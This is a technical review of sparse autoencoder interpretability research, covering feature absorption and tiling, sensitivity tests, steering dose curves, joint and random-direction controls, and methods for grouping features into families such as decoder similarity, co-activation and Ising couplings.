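| Absorption | Where a specific word or context occurs | Activation returns | Drops when the word or context appears |

These patterns are idealised, and some cases will be hard to classify. When a prompt gives the temperature as a number, each value has its own token, so a feature for the token "100" could absorb a heat feature at that temperature alone. This would look like a narrow tile at 100 degrees. Writing the number in words, or describing boiling water without giving its temperature, would help to distinguish absorption from tiling. Similar decoder directions don't reliably indicate either cause, because neighbouring tiles also overlap in direction.

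### How often features miss similar text

The first-letter test requires a concept with known answers, but the test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) works for almost any frequent feature. It measures sensitivity, the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that already activate it. Chanin and colleagues' "begins with S" feature would lose some sensitivity because it doesn't activate on "short". The paper describes absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity.

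For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it. Ten were the strongest examples, and five were drawn from the rest with a preference for strong activations. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new texts that activate the feature. The prompt contained no description of the feature, so a poor description can't lower the score. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

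Most features scored well on sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. These features came from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. A clear label is therefore usually a fair guide, but a researcher who checks only the label will sometimes choose a feature that misses at least half the relevant text.

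A low score could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues tested this by having people compare new texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. The judges rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. The sample was small and one of the researchers helped with the ratings, but the result makes it unlikely that unsuitable texts caused most of the failures.

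Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In Gemma Scope, it dropped from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, showed the same decline on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. At a fixed dictionary size, sensitivity was higher when L0 was higher. Absorption also gets worse with larger dictionaries and lower L0.

The match doesn't show that absorption is the main cause, because low sensitivity can have other causes. A JumpReLU feature may be just below its threshold on the new text. In a TopK SAE, other features may push the feature out of the top k. A split feature may depend on a detail that neither the language model nor the human judges noticed. To attribute a failure to absorption, a researcher would have to find the feature that is active instead and show that it carries the missing direction.

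High sensitivity does not rule out absorption either. A feature that misses one word in twenty still has an expected score of about 0.95, even if the missed words are all at one end of a scale. The test also records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly, and it starts mostly from the strongest examples. A feature that is inactive on the lower half of a scale could therefore score 1 if all the new texts resemble the top. To test graded behaviour, a researcher would need to generate texts at each level of the scale and calculate sensitivity separately for each level.

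In comparing SAEs of different sizes, Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This removed 51 per cent of features from the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent from those with a million. The features that remained were probably simpler than average, so the true decline might be larger or smaller than the reported one. The decline still persisted when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features were active.

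### When a broad feature can survive

Dorrell's analysis of ideal dictionaries showed that no optimal feature is active only when another one is. It also gives a more general condition for which features can coexist, derived by checking whether a small change to the features could lower the training loss. The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives an example of such a change. Starting from no absorption (δ = 0), even a little absorption lowers the penalty, so a dictionary that keeps the parent and child fully separate is not optimal.

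For two features, the condition is easy to state. Let θ be the angle between their decoder directions, and m₂ the average activation of the second feature over all inputs. Then

−cos θ must lie within the range of f₂/m₂ − 1 on inputs where f₁ = 0

and the same must hold with the two features exchanged. If the second feature is also inactive on some of these inputs, the range starts at −1. If it is sometimes strongly active while the first is inactive, the range extends well above zero, and almost any angle is allowed. With more features, the list of all the cosines must lie inside the convex hull of the scaled activations, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of them.

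Applying this to the toy model shows why the broad feature develops a gap. Suppose the parent's and child's features are fully separate and at right angles, so cos θ = 0. When the parent's feature is inactive, the child's is always inactive too, and the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition fails because the range doesn't include zero. It would hold only if cos θ were 1, making the two directions identical.

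After full absorption, the parent's feature is inactive on 80 per cent of inputs, including those with the child. The child's feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, so its activation on those inputs is 20 times its average, and the range runs from −1 to 19. The two directions are now u and u + v. Their cosine is 0.71, and −0.71 lies inside the range. With the features exchanged, the range runs from −1 to 4, which also includes −0.71. The dictionary now passes the test because its two features are never active on the same input.

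Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one part is "none of the other categories". The "dog" feature comes to mean "any dog whose breed has no feature of its own", just as the "begins with S" feature came to exclude certain S words. Chanin and colleagues distinguish the two because an ordinary split, such as one between "l" and "L", is easy to recognise, while the exceptions in absorption seem arbitrary. The mathematics is similar, but the difference matters in practice to anyone who relies on a feature's label.

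The condition predicts that a broad feature is less likely to develop gaps when the more specific one sometimes occurs without it. If "furious" often appeared in phrases such as "a furious pace", its feature would sometimes be active while the anger feature was not, and the two could remain separate. But meeting this necessary condition doesn't guarantee a feature without gaps. In the toy model where 5 per cent of the child's occurrences were without the parent, separate features would meet the condition, yet the trained SAE still showed partial absorption.

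A small dictionary with no feature for "furious" wouldn't necessarily have a cleaner anger feature. Dorrell shows that if a concept missing from the dictionary occurs only when a broad feature is active, an optimal dictionary must mix some of the missing concept's direction into the broad feature. The anger feature would then respond partly to the word "furious" itself, and its activation might be too high on those prompts instead of too low.

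Dorrell tested the first condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On the kind of web text used in training, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 active features violated it. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, or computer code, and they tended to involve hierarchies. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words was active almost everywhere, including whenever a particular grammatical feature was active. The test covered only pairs and samples of up to 100 features, but the results suggest that training removes strict hierarchies only for the text it uses. Prompts built from a template can differ greatly from that text. Features that are normally independent may therefore form a hierarchy on those prompts, and a list of exceptions compiled on ordinary web text may not apply.

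## What happens when one feature or several are changed

A gap in a feature's response also distorts causal tests, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. In the invented example, the anger feature is inactive on "furious". If the model's apology score equals the total amount of the anger direction in its activations, ablating the anger feature lowers the score to 0 at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the score also falls to 0 for half the complaints, but it stays at 5 for the half with "furious", because the feature for that word still adds the anger direction. The mean at level 5 is therefore 2.5. Ablating both features would bring the score to 0 at every level, but a researcher who ablated only the anger feature could easily conclude that the strongest apologies have a separate cause.

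### What one edit does to a tiled concept

Tiling hides effects in a similar way. Suppose that a model answers "yes" when the weighted mean of the six tiles on the quarter circle is above 50. At 40 degrees, ablating the tile centred on 36 leaves only the tile at 54 active, so the mean rises from 41.3 to 54 and the answer changes. At 20 degrees, the mean falls from 21.1 to 18 and the answer stays the same. At 60 degrees, the tile is already inactive, so the ablation has no effect. The ablation changes the answer only between 36 and about 51 degrees, so an average over the whole scale would show a small effect, and a test at 20 or 60 would show none. That null result wouldn't rule out that the model uses the concept, or even this particular tile.

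Steering has a different problem, because adding the direction at 36 degrees turns activation vectors towards 36 degrees, whichever side they start on. The table gives the angle and length of the vector after each amount is added.

| Dose | Starting at 20° | Starting at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −62°, length 0.28 | 138°, length 0.42 |
| 0 | 20°, length 1 | 60°, length 1 |
| 1 | 28°, length 1.98 | 48°, length 1.96 |
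| 4 | 33°, length 4.97 | 41°, length 4.93 |

No positive dose takes the value past 36, so the effect levels off while the vector grows to about five times its normal length. The negative dose takes the value outside the scale of 0 to 90. The same dose raises a low value and lowers a high one, so the average effect could be close to zero. The feature would then look unrelated to the behaviour, even if the model always used the curve in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this problem by moving activations from one centroid to the next.

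### Single features on the steering grid

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) treats this test as one cell of a grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are a single feature, a set of features steered together, and a random direction that distorts the activations by the same amount.

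Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, which answers open questions such as "what fascinates you?" with a narrow vocabulary from the philosophy of mind. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on these answers than on other answers, including practical ones such as recipes. To steer the model, they scaled a feature's decoder direction to length 1, multiplied it by c, and added the result at every token, with c ranging from −1,000 to 1,000. The model's activation vectors at the steered layer have an average length of about 1,577, so the edits were large.

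The table shows three of the features. For the first, the measure is the share of answers to questions about the model's identity that contain a disclaimer, such as a statement that it is a language model. For the other two, the measure is the share of answers that contain at least one of eight philosophical nouns. The figures in brackets are the share of answers that a standard detector of loops and very short outputs flagged as broken.

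| Strength c | Self-disclaimer feature | Feature 22082 | Feature 2932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% (10.4%) | 0% (6.9%) | 2.8% (0%) |
| −500 | 72.9% (0%) | 9.7% (1.4%) | 18.1% (0%) |
| 0 | 87.5% (0%) | 50.0% (0%) | 48.6% (0%) |
| 500 | 34.4% (0%) | 98.6% (0%) | 51.4% (4.2%) |
| 1,000 | 0% (2.1%) | 91.7% (5.6%) | 1.4% (88.9%) |

The self-disclaimer feature is named for the disclaimers that were common in the answers that activated it most. The disclaimer rate is highest without steering and falls when the feature is steered in either direction, so the feature does not simply control disclaimers. At a strength of 500, the model often replaces the disclaimer with contemplative text about the nature of thought, and introspective words rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature within its usual range but not what the direction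 does beyond it.

Feature 22082, labelled as humans creating art, has a much more graded effect. Its curve rises across almost the whole range of strengths, with a small drop at the end where some of the text breaks down. The curve for feature 2932, labelled as metaphysical questions, also rises and then falls, but it falls because nearly nine in ten answers at the highest strength are word loops or jumbled tokens, which contain few philosophical nouns. A falling dose curve can therefore reflect a change in behaviour or a loss of coherent text, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

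The detector in the table is also too lenient, because it catches a word repeated six times in a row but not a phrase that keeps returning. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, and compared it with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. For the self-disclaimer feature at 500, diversity was 0.46 times that of the unsteered answers. Only 12 of 96 answers repeated no five-word sequence and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. So the disclaimers disappear, but fluent text in a second voice replaces them in only a minority of answers.

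Gemma-2-2B-it gives a cleaner example. At a strength of −200, a similar feature makes the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6 per cent, while diversity stays at 0.98 of normal and 88.9 per cent of answers are intact. The disclaimer rate falls from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, so the new voice often appears alongside the disclaimer. Between −200 and 200, the disclaimer rate never falls as the strength increases. At 400, it drops to 55.6 per cent, but diversity is only 0.51 of normal. The Gemma result is good evidence that a label can be incomplete, but in both models the disclaimer rate falls at higher strengths only where the text is already deteriorating.

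### Three features suppressed together

The second row of the grid is more directly relevant to feature families. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three of Qwen's features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder. At a strength of −500, suppressing any one of them left practical answers, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. Suppressing all three at that strength produced answers laid out like a recipe but filled with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Suppressing two at a time mostly left the recipe and the instructions for changing a tyre readable, but every pair broke the explanation of a car engine.

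One explanation is that editing three features moves the activations further than editing one. The three directions are nearly at right angles, with pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, so their sum has a length of 1.91, and a joint edit at strength −500 moves the activations by about 955. The joint edit should therefore be compared with edits at −1,000 to a single feature and to random directions. All three kinds of edit made the activation vectors 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and left them with a cosine of 0.64 to the originals.

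| Edit | Answers with placeholder codes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three features together at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8–18.7% |
| Philosophy feature alone at −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.2–6.0% |
| 50 random directions at −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.1–0.5% |
| Five unrelated sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 (0%) | 0–1.1% |

The joint edit is clearly different from the random ones. Most of its codes came from the two prompts with the most rigid format, but on the recipe alone the count was still 4 of 12 for the joint edit and 2 of 400 for the random ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched the unrelated sets for length and chose them because they were active on practical prompts. These sets show that three arbitrary features don't have the same effect. The difference between the joint edit and the single-feature edit is less certain because their intervals overlap.

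These counts cover only one pattern of damage. The loop detector flagged 8.5 per cent of answers as broken with random directions, 4.2 per cent with the joint edit, and between 8 and 54 per cent with the unrelated sets. Random directions also do damage, so the comparison has to cover the kind of damage as well as the amount.

Most of the apparent difference between amplifying one feature and amplifying three came from the size of the edit. At a strength of 500, amplifying the three features together put philosophical nouns into 88.9 per cent of practical answers, while amplifying the philosophy feature alone put them into none. At 1,000, where the single edit distorts the activations about as much as the joint edit does at 500, amplifying the philosophy feature alone put them into 55.6 per cent.

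On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing three features broke 20.8 per cent of practical answers, compared with 12.5 per cent for one feature at a matched size. The intervals overlap heavily. Matched random directions broke none of 120 answers. Across the three models, the evidence that feature directions do more damage than random ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that several features together do something that one cannot.

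The experiment also differs from ablating a family of features because it subtracted a fixed amount at every token instead of setting the features to zero. The three features came from a ranking that favoured low activity on recipes, so zeroing them there would probably have changed little, whereas a strength of −500 pushes the activations well below zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not show that the three are splits of one broader feature. Neighbouring tiles on the quarter circle have a cosine of 0.95, and only the tiles at the two ends are at right angles. The study also didn't vary a continuous concept, so it bears on graded behaviour only by analogy. It supports testing features jointly because individual tests can miss an effect, but it doesn't measure how often members of a real family compensate for one another.

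### A screen of fifty features

To look for more features like the self-disclaimer one, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with each of Qwen's 50 top-ranked features at five strengths, generating 12,000 answers. They decided in advance to count a feature as switching if the frequency of words typical of its strongest examples fell at least 30 percentage points from its peak, while fewer than 10 per cent of the answers were broken and the text stayed fairly predictable to the unsteered model.

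The rule classified 38 features as monotonic or flat, 11 as breaking the text and one as a switch. The steered answers for that last feature turned out to be single words separated by commas, a form of repetition that the detector misses. The screen therefore found no further coherent switch.

This is not evidence that such switches are rare. The rule didn't flag the self-disclaimer feature, whose typical words became more common when the model changed voice. The predictability criterion also favours repetitive text over a coherent change of voice, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. Qwen's text was already repetitive at the steering strengths that changed its vocabulary, so there was little coherent text in which to find a switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't run the screen on Gemma or Llama, whose steered text stayed more coherent.

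### Predicting an effect from activations

Steering every feature at many strengths takes a lot of computation, but predicting the results from each feature's response curve may not work. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a simple example of how the prediction can fail. Suppose two parts of the activation vector always have the same value X and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but adding to it has no effect. They point out that splitting and absorption can produce this kind of dependence between features by spreading a concept over several of them.

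For a given edit, they compare two predictions. One comes from a regression of the output on the feature's activation across ordinary prompts. The other, which they call attribution, uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each activation changes slightly. If Δ is the edit and F the output, the attribution is the average over prompts of

Δ · ∇F

Computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The study covered four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. The evaluation used 1,755 held-out prompts.

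The median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the regression slope, so the regression greatly overstated what steering would do. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the regression. The regression looks worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It used only the last token, so it missed the many features that were active only on earlier ones. Regressions on activations averaged over all tokens fixed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

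When prompted for the language people commonly speak in Turkey, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the contrast, but the wider comparison also found that sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger average effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task.

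Meeting the prediction requirement does not show that a feature influences graded behaviour. A feature may track temperature and predict the probability of recommending a coat on every ordinary sentence, yet have no effect on that probability. The gradient is a better guide to a feature's influence, but only for small changes. It remained accurate for most features when the change was about as large as the feature's strongest natural activation. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Researchers still need to test changes of many sizes to see how the behaviour varies with them.

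### Predicting an effect from geometry

The dictionary contains some information about steering before the model processes any text. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest dose of a feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. For 75 to 300 features in each setting, they compared this dose with the feature's neighbour density, which is its average cosine with the 50 nearest decoder directions.

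Features with close neighbours tended to need smaller doses. The rank correlation between closeness and dose was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.546 across 73 features. In the same layer of Gemma-2-2B it was −0.288, or −0.435 with a dictionary four times as large, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was about −0.2. The geometric measures scored between 0.61 and 0.82 at separating easy features from hard ones, where guessing would score 0.5. They could rank features but could barely predict how large a dose each one needed.

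Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between feature directions. Steering with one feature by a dose α also moves the activations along each neighbouring feature's direction, by about α times the cosine between the two directions. If the neighbours also promote refusal, this movement helps reach the threshold. In the Gemma-2-9B setting, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

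If a larger dictionary has split a concept into features with similar decoder directions, steering with one of them also steers along most of the others. The effect may therefore come from the whole group even though the edit uses only one decoder vector, and a strong result in a single-feature experiment may be weak evidence about that feature's own role.

The correlation vanished in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B, and in Qwen3-8B it was near zero among the features that reached the threshold. The study covered only refusals and positive doses, and in a check the keyword classifier found only 57.5 per cent of the refusals. The study filtered out broken text using length, repeated tokens and predictability, but similar measures had missed recycled phrases in the steering-grid study. A minimum dose also doesn't show whether the effect keeps growing at higher doses.

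Duan (2026) asked in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* which features would steer cleanly. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models at a fixed dose and measured two properties. Stability is the cosine similarity between the change in the model's output on one text and the average change over all texts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

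A regression predicted these measures better than how often a feature fires did. Its inputs included decoder geometry, how often features are active together and a feature's direct effect on word probabilities. The average gain in rank correlation was 0.39 for GPT-2-small, 0.42 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B. Duan then used the predictions to choose features for a test on new texts.

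| Model | Stability: predicted clean / messy | Collateral spread: predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The most useful predictor differed between models, so no simple geometric rule holds across them. In GPT-2-small, changing features in crowded parts of the dictionary disturbed more features downstream. Together with the refusal results, this suggests that the easiest features to steer may also be the least specific, though no study has tested ease of steering and specificity in the same setting.

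The low stability in the two larger models is a more basic problem for the claim that one feature explains graded behaviour. Even Llama's predicted-clean features had an average cosine of only 0.22, so the same dose changed the output in quite different ways from one text to the next. Duan measured changes across the whole vocabulary. A narrower outcome, such as the probability of recommending a coat, might be more consistent, but a researcher would have to test this on the behaviour in question.

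### The case for steering with one feature

The strongest evidence for single features comes from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). The paper responds to AxBench, a benchmark on which Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE features steered worse than simple baselines. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

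Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were the cause. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, and matched each feature to the tag that its activity predicted best. A good match required the feature to be active on posts with the tag and inactive on others. After filtering for features with some effect on the output, they kept up to 50 matches per site. They then tried fixing each feature's activation at values from 100 to 575, chose the best value for each feature, and tested it on instructions they had not used to choose it.

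With these labels, steering with single features in Gemma-2-9b-it worked almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and far better than the SAE steering that Wu and colleagues had reported. Prompting the model to mention the concept still worked better, despite the title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well.

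Removing the filter for output effects made little difference, so features chosen almost entirely by their activations had strong effects on the text. This result and the apparently conflicting one from Guo and colleagues can both hold if activations indicate a feature's topic fairly well but the size of its effect poorly. The studies tested different things. Making a model mention baseball allows a large edit at every token, with a strength tuned to the feature. Predicting how much a small edit changes the probability of a particular answer is much harder.

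AxBench doesn't test graded change either. In one example, steering with an "alcohol" feature made the model translate "good evening" into French correctly and then advise the user to drink responsibly. The answer received full marks for including the concept. The feature would score no higher if the amount of advice rose steadily with steering strength, or if its natural activation matched how much a text was about alcohol.

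A feature can control a concept well but measure it badly, because its activation depends on the encoder, while the effect of steering depends on the decoder direction. In the anger example, absorption leaves the feature inactive on "furious" complaints, which halves the slope of its response curve. But its decoder direction is still the anger direction, so adding two units of it raises the apology score by two on every complaint, including those where the feature is inactive. Steering would therefore produce a perfect dose curve. This would show that the direction affects the behaviour, but not whether the feature's activation explains how the model normally behaves.

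### A minimum causal test

A claim that one feature explains a graded behaviour needs a test at several values of the concept. For each value, the researcher records the behaviour across several wordings before editing any feature.

1. **Change the feature alone, in both directions.** This means setting it to zero and adding at least two positive and two negative doses. Some should be within the feature's natural range, since very large doses may show only how the model breaks.
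2. **Change the family together.** The joint edit should be compared with the single edit at the same dose and at the same total length.
3. **Repeat the edits with random directions.** These should change the length and direction of the activation vector by the same amount. Unrelated sets of features, matched in the same way, make a stricter control.
4. **Check the text at every dose.** A loop detector is not enough. The researcher should also compare lexical diversity with unedited answers to the same prompts and read a sample.

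If the output is the probability of a single word, there is no text to check, but researchers can check the total probability of all sensible answers instead. For example, if "yes" and "no" both become unlikely, a change in their ratio means little.

For a tiled concept, the joint edit needs more care than adding the same dose of every feature. The six directions on the quarter circle add up to a vector at 45 degrees, so equal doses would pull every value towards the middle of the scale. To move from a value t to another value s, the researcher can change each feature by the difference between its average activations at the two values:

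x′ = x + (f₁(s) − f₁(t))d₁ + (f₂(s) − f₂(t))d₂ + …

Changing several features together keeps the edited activations close to the curve, to the extent that the features reconstruct it. If one feature is enough, changing it alone should move the behaviour about as far as changing them together does, at every starting value and in both directions.

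## How to find and read a feature family

The quality of a joint edit depends on its list of features. To build this list, a researcher chooses candidates and decides which belong together. The researcher then needs a rule for reading the concept's value from the group, and a test of that rule on inputs not used in the earlier steps. Choices made during these steps can easily make a family look better than it is.

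### Choosing candidates

When the researcher knows the concept, the simplest method is to rank features by how much their average activation varies across the concept's values, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count. For yes-or-no concepts, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ranked features by the difference in average activation between examples with and without the concept. Applying that rule to a scale, by comparing its lower half with its upper half, would miss any tile centred on the boundary, because the tile would have the same average activation in both halves and score zero.

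Ranking by variance favours features with large activations. Dividing by each feature's total variance on the same sentences corrects this, and gives the share of its variation that comes from the concept's value rather than the wording. The list still contains any feature whose activation changes with the number in the sentence. For temperatures, it might include features for summer, the digit 7 and boiling water. Grouping is meant to separate these.

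### Grouping by decoder direction

The best-known grouping method comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They were looking for representations that need several dimensions at once. Their definition excludes a representation if a rotation can split it into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog.

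Two features could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that a large dictionary will instead have many features in that plane that point in similar directions. Their simplest procedure computes the cosine between each pair of decoder directions, links pairs above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster.

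Linking through neighbours helps with tiling. On the quarter circle, a threshold of 0.9 keeps all six tiles together, even though the two end tiles are at right angles. But a single link between two families merges them.

For GPT-2 Small, they sorted about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters using spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups. They looked through roughly 500 clusters and found three clear circles, for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had 65,536 features, too many for that method, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected some 2,000 of these and found weekdays and months again, but no other obvious case.

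The seven weekdays form only seven groups of points around a circle, so they can't show whether the scale is continuous. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", and the activations moved from Monday's position towards Tuesday's.

If the threshold is low, all the features join one giant cluster, and if it is high, each feature is alone. The weekday cluster appeared only at thresholds in between, although that range was reasonably wide. Engels and colleagues don't know whether they found so few circles because the method is weak, because most such representations have more than two dimensions, or because there aren't many to find.

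Work on other models suggests that decoder directions are better at showing which features are related than where a family ends. *Llama Scope* (2024) starts from a feature for events that harmed humanity and collects its nearest neighbours in three dictionaries, 24 of them from one four times as large as the others. All 36 concern wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events, though the paper warns that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity of meaning. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) reports clear structure among the curve-detecting features in an SAE for the image model InceptionV1, but blurred borders between families.

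### Grouping by activity

Instead of comparing directions, a researcher can compare when features are active. Conditional co-activation is the probability that feature j is active when feature i is. Pearson correlation measures whether their activations rise and fall together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two features are active together with how often they would be by chance:

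PMI = ln[P(i and j) / (P(i)P(j))]

The table gives these measures for invented pairs in which each feature is active on 10 per cent of tokens. For simplicity, the correlations use only whether a feature is active. The last column uses the Ising model, discussed later, and considers each pair alone.

| Pair | Active together | Conditional co-activation | Correlation | PMI | Ising coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
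| Overlapping tiles | 5% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.61 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated features | 1% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant tiles | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.10 | −2.30 | −0.63 |

Correlation barely distinguishes distant tiles from unrelated features. If two features are each active on a fraction p of tokens, their on-off correlation can't be lower than −p/(1−p), which is −0.11 here and −0.01 if p is 1 per cent. Features in large dictionaries are usually even rarer, so correlation can detect tiles that overlap but not tiles that exclude each other.

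Rarity is a problem for the other measures too. If two tiles are each active on 0.3 per cent of tokens, they would both be active by chance on only 9 tokens in a million, so finding no overlap is weak evidence that they exclude each other. The pattern is much easier to detect in text where the concept always appears, but if that text is built from a template, features that respond to the template's fixed words will also be active together.

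*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds families in which specific children tend to be active with a broad parent but rarely with each other. It divides the number of times two features are active together by how often each is active, and keeps only the strong links. A method that requires every member to co-occur with every other would break up such a family. Full absorption removes even the links to the parent, so a measure that counts only joint activity would show no connection between the feature for "short" and the one for "begins with S".

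### The pairwise Ising model

The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, treats exclusion as a relation in its own right. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The field hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes what remains between two features once the model has accounted for all the others. If it is zero, knowing whether i is active says nothing more about j, given the rest of the pattern.

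For two features alone, the coupling has a simple form:

J = ¼ ln[p(both) p(neither) / (p(only i) p(only j))]

A positive coupling means that two features tend to be active together and inactive together, while a negative one means that each tends to be active without the other. With more than two features, the couplings can also exclude correlations that arise only through other features. For example, if a "sunscreen" feature and a "thermometer" feature each go with a "hot weather" feature but have no other connection, their activity is correlated but the coupling between them is zero.

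*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses the signs of the couplings between features to describe how a dictionary represents a concept. A small group with mostly positive couplings indicates capture, where the same few features together represent every value of the concept. A large group with mostly negative couplings indicates shattering, where different features cover different parts of the concept. A large group with mixed signs indicates dilution. Strong couplings of either sign are evidence that features belong together, so Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign when they divide features into communities, which are groups whose features are coupled more strongly to each other than to features outside the group. They then check whether a few principal components describe each group's activations.

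A negative coupling can indicate either tiling or absorption, because an absorbed parent and its child also exclude each other. To tell them apart, the researcher still has to reword the sentences while holding the value fixed. The model also omits how strongly each feature is active, and the number of couplings grows with the square of the dictionary size, reaching about 537 million for 32,768 features.

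On synthetic data with known shapes, the couplings recovered the correct groups well when about 8 to 16 features were active at once. With fewer active, the blocks were weak because unrelated shapes shared features, and with many more, the blocks fragmented. Fragmentation is the more worrying problem because Bhalla and colleagues place the SAEs they trained on Llama in this dilution regime.

### A comparison on nine features

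Bhalla and colleagues compared all five measures on Llama-3.1-8B. They used labels to find the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and computed the similarity of every pair. A good measure should give high values within a concept and low values between concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder similarity and Pearson correlation did not separate them clearly, and the paper does not place PMI in either group.

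Nine features make only 36 pairs, of which 9 are within a concept, and the comparison uses maps of the similarities, with no numerical score. The concepts are also easy to tell apart. Separating temperature from season or humidity would be a harder test and closer to what a study of graded behaviour needs. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model and takes far less compute, so there is little reason from these results to prefer the Ising model for a first look.

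The failure of decoder similarity seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who used it to find weekday clusters in two other models. The results may differ because their clusters could include every feature in the neighbourhood. Three features from different parts of the week may point in quite different directions, and comparing only those three leaves out the members that would link them. Bhalla and colleagues object more generally that features that capture a concept may be nearly at right angles. For example, no cosine threshold would group the four features that represent a ring in the experiments by Michaud and colleagues.

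The Ising method also recovered temperature, colours and political bias from a whole dictionary without labels. But Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several things blur the pattern of which features are active together.

### Reading the value

Once the group is settled, the next step is to compute a value for the concept from the group's activations. The right method depends on whether the dictionary has tiled the concept or absorbed part of it. The table below applies four methods to the two invented examples from earlier, the six tiles on the quarter circle and the anger feature with its exception for "furious".

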